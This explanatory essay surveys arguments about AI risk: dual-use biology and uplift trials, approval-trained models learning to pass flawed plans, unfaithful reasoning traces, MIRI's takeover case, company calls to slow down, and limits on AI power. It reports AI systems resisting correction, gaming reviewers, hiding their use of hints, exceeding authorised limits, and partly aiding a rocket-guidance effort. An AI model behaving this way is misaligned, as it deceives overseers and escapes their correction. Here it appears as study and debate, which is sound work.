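Many people reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is morally right and then want to do it. On this view, a goal like counting sand is a mistake that a good enough thinker would correct, like an error in arithmetic. Bostrom answers that if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, a machine could believe that cruelty is wrong and have no desire to avoid it. Even if Hume was mistaken, a stronger desire could override the moral belief. A machine could also be excellent at planning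 but lack the ability to grasp moral truths.

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Someone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence can reject the thesis, but would then need another word for the ability of a machine that lacks this insight and can still plan better than everyone else.

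The thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to think that bad goals are likely. Today's language models learn from human writing, and their behaviour starts out much closer to human purposes than that of a mind picked at random from all possible minds. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much of this closeness survives further training.

### The symmetry argument

Anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases should also expect it to be capable of great harm. To stop a virus, researchers need to know how it enters cells and escapes the immune system, and the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous. Knowledge and tools that can be used for both good and harm are called dual use.

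In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but he also asks the industry to slow down. In his 2024 forecast, the period began only once powerful AI arrived. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that his "country of geniuses" could produce anything from words and videos to biological agents and weapons.

We can infer little from ability alone about how often harm will happen, since every surgeon is able to kill patients but very few choose to. But the argument does rule out the popular view that AI will be powerful enough to end disease but too weak to be dangerous. Someone who expects the benefits without the danger has to show that hardly anyone will use that power for harm, or that doing harm is more difficult than doing good.

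### How slow steps limit attackers

The need to run experiments limits how much AI can speed up medicine, and it limits attackers too. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to make biological weapons and failed. The anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether an AI could supply the skill that such a group lacked. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to use language models, while the rest had only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the people with AI completed the full sequence, compared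 with 6.6 per cent of the others. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), though chance could explain the differences.

This result is only partly reassuring. So few people finished that the trial could easily have failed to detect a doubling of the success rate, and the mid-2025 models it tested were much weaker than those of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

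The developers' own judgements from 2026 are more worrying. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In its June system card (a report on its pre-release tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1.

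MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the same finding for a later model, Mythos 5.1. It points out that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work, and that the newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May. Even Anthropic therefore has to rely heavily on expert judgement about a risk that changes with every release.

The trial and the system cards are compatible, because better advice should help a trained team with a good laboratory far more than a beginner. The beginner may still contaminate every dish of cells even with perfect instructions, while the team may lack only the design. The militants in northern Yemen who used Claude's coding tools to write guidance software for rockets were somewhere in between. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Claude blocked many of their requests but answered some. When a guided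 rocket failed in a test, they went back to Claude to find out why, but they never got the weapon to work.

### Why defence may be slower

Attackers and defenders both have to work in laboratories, but defenders have more to do afterward. Unlike a weapon, a medicine must be safe for nearly everyone who takes it, and regulators need proof of that. A virus also copies and spreads itself, whereas factories have to produce every dose of a vaccine and health workers have to deliver it.

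Suppose an engineered virus has infected 100 people and the number of infections doubles every three days. If nothing slowed the spread, infections would pass 100 million in 60 days. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Trials and production took most of the next 11 months. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week.

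Software has a similar problem. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but the owners of those computers had not installed it.

Defenders have far more laboratories, money and skilled people than any terrorist group, and they can work openly. They can also prepare with good masks and air filters, which work even against viruses that nobody has thought of yet, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make dangerous sequences. These measures need money and organisation more than brilliance, so they could go unused for the same reasons that mosquito nets do.

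Slow physical steps therefore don't limit the two sides equally, because they mostly delay an attacker before a weapon is released and a defender afterwards. If AI made it much easier to produce a dangerous virus, defenders who had waited for the attack before preparing would be in serious trouble, however intelligent their own machines were.

### Judging answers that people cannot follow

Even if nobody misuses it, a machine could do harm by giving people wrong answers that look right. Software can check each step of the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although mathematicians have not yet worked through it. There is no comparable check for a plan to reform pensions, because the effects take decades, there is no identical country in which to try the alternative, and people disagree about what would count as success.

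Training can make the problem worse if it rewards human approval. Suppose a model writes 100 plans, of which 10 are good and 90 have a serious flaw. Reviewers approve all 10 good plans and, because they miss the flaw, 9 of the flawed ones. Training then makes the model more likely to write plans like these 19, of which 53 per cent are good, up from 10 per cent of the original 100. But a good plan and a flawed one that passes earn the same reward, so more training of this kind can't teach the model to prefer the good one. On a harder subject, where reviewers miss half the flaws, 45 flawed plans pass and only 18 per cent of the approved plans are good.

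Several things might help:

- People can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this can be incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it used a hint, mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.
- A second AI can look for flaws, although the olympiad system's judges shared some of its weaknesses.
- People can break a plan into smaller claims and test the ones that come true or fail soon, such as a forecast of next year's pension contributions.
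- A government can try a plan on a small scale first, if the plan is one that it can reverse.

How convincing an answer sounds is a poor test, since accurate claims had no clear advantage over inaccurate ones in the persuasion experiments.

### MIRI's case for catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

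1. AI will go far beyond human ability, and may do so quickly.
2. A system that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep working towards an outcome whatever gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, changing its plans after every surprise but never its aim of winning.
3. Developers cannot reliably choose that outcome. They grow neural networks by training, and training tends to produce rough substitutes for the intended goal. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, for example, and people ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food. This was a good guide to nutrition until somebody invented junk food.
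4. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after being switched off or altered. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A machine with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction.
5. In a conflict with a superintelligence, people would lose.

A machine could harm people without hating them. MIRI compares people's position to that of crabgrass on a building site, which builders clear because it is in the way. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

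MIRI also answers the objection that experiments are slow. It imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, fitting nearly 200 years of thinking into a week. It accepts that they would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, because they would still have to test it, but it expects them to plan as carefully as the designers of space probes, who run cheap simulations because every real test is expensive. They might also work with microbes or tiny machines, which allow quicker experiments and can copy themselves.

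The third step is probably the weakest. Junk food shows that a learned goal can differ from the one that training rewards, but developers, unlike evolution, can examine the results and try again. Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low. MIRI replies that observing a system with no chance of taking over shows little about what it would do if it had one, just as watching a politician play a board game doesn't show whether he will abuse power. This is a problem for anyone who relies on tests, but it also means that hardly any good behaviour could count as evidence against MIRI's view. The figure of 90 per cent is a judgement and was not derived from data.

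Other worried experts give lower figures. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, so the difference between these estimates matters less for policy than it might seem.

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", which would require governments to track advanced chips and confine the most powerful AI work to a few monitored places.

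### Calls for caution from the companies

Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026 for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the creation of better AI, and AI agents from more than one company had acted outside their authorised limits that year. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

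Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. He still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

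The November essay also announced that, as a first voluntary step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, so the waiting periods would total 12 weeks.

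Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving". *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that people could hardly keep control of AI that improved itself without any constraint. Wang also thinks the limit on models is "no longer intelligence" but specialised know-how, practical connections to other systems, and experiments. If he is right, the need for experiments may give people some time to react, though experiments on AI itself are mostly software and run much faster than clinical trials.

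In TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, says he fears that AI could progress faster than people can "understand or monitor". He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask governments to do so. Wang replied that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to go to customers rather than to self-improving AI.

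In September U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go much further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

Warnings from people who would lose money by slowing down deserve some weight. Companies rarely advertise a product by saying that customers may lose control of it, so marketing is a weak explanation for the warnings. A better reason for doubt is that companies have taken only small voluntary steps, since a company that slows down alone mostly gives its lead to a rival.

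### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think MIRI and the companies should worry about an AI's power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, rather than its intelligence. A clever system does harm only if it has power, and people decide how much to give it. A bank could let an AI read its accounts and suggest trades without letting it move money. Engineers already have many ways to limit a system's power, including restricted permissions, monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a process when something goes wrong.

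They also doubt that a machine with a foolish goal would ever get enough power to cause a catastrophe. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs first, so nobody would put it in charge of large ones.

MIRI expects a sufficiently intelligent system to do small jobs well in order to be given large ones. The two sides disagree about whether good behaviour with little power predicts good behaviour with a lot. It probably does to a fair degree for present systems. To tell whether it does for much more capable ones, researchers would need a way to look inside a network and identify its aims, and no existing method does this reliably.

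Competition is a more immediate difficulty, because an AI agent that must ask permission for everything is less useful than one that can spend money and change software by itself. A cautious company may therefore lose business to a careless one. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach requires laws or customers that reward caution, much as airlines must satisfy safety regulators before carrying passengers.

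### Could AI remove more danger than it adds?

An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. It accepts that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but points out that others could use it to develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that works against all such viruses. It also lists asteroids, runaway climate change and the collapse of food supplies as threats that AI might reduce. A ban on superintelligence could block the tools that people need against these threats.

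The case for using AI to protect against other threats depends on how probable each threat is, and the probabilities differ enormously. Asteroids a kilometre or more across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. If AI removed that risk entirely but added a 1 per cent chance of an equally bad catastrophe, the risk added would be 50 times the risk removed. The case therefore has to rest on larger risks such as engineered pandemics, where AI helps people who want to cause one as well as those trying to prevent it.

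But the essay also expresses doubt that machines can improve themselves without limit, which suggests a stronger version of its case. A good universal vaccine might require only a modest advance on today's biology, while taking over the world would require an enormous one. If progress levelled off between the two, people would get much of the benefit and avoid the catastrophe that MIRI describes. This answers the symmetry argument well for loss of control, but much less well for misuse, since making a virus deadlier might also require only a modest advance.

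### Power in the hands of the owners

If developers solved alignment completely, every AI system would pursue exactly the goals its developers or users intended, and would therefore obey whoever owned it. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of superintelligence and thinks the danger lies with the people who control the software. Governments and companies can already use AI to watch large populations and monitor employees.

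Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with machines that could do the work of soldiers, police and tax officials would depend much less on anyone's consent. The obedience that makes a machine safe in a hospital would also let a dictator use it to carry out orders that people might refuse.

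Only a few organisations can afford to build the most capable systems. Lichtenberg reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mainly because of AI. According to Quartz, one fear in Amodei's January essay is that power will grow faster than institutions. Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, and he argues against a pause partly because somebody worse might build these systems first, an argument every competitor can make about the others.

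Spreading the technology widely would reduce its owners' power, but it would give more people the means to make weapons. Restricting it to a few monitored sites, as MIRI proposes, would make misuse harder but give whoever controlled the sites a great deal of power. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions partly because they concentrate power, and would rather make society better able to withstand attacks.

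Good (1962) wanted the world to have, sooner or later, only one intelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Having only one would prevent a war between machines, but anyone who took control of it would have no rival with a machine of its own.
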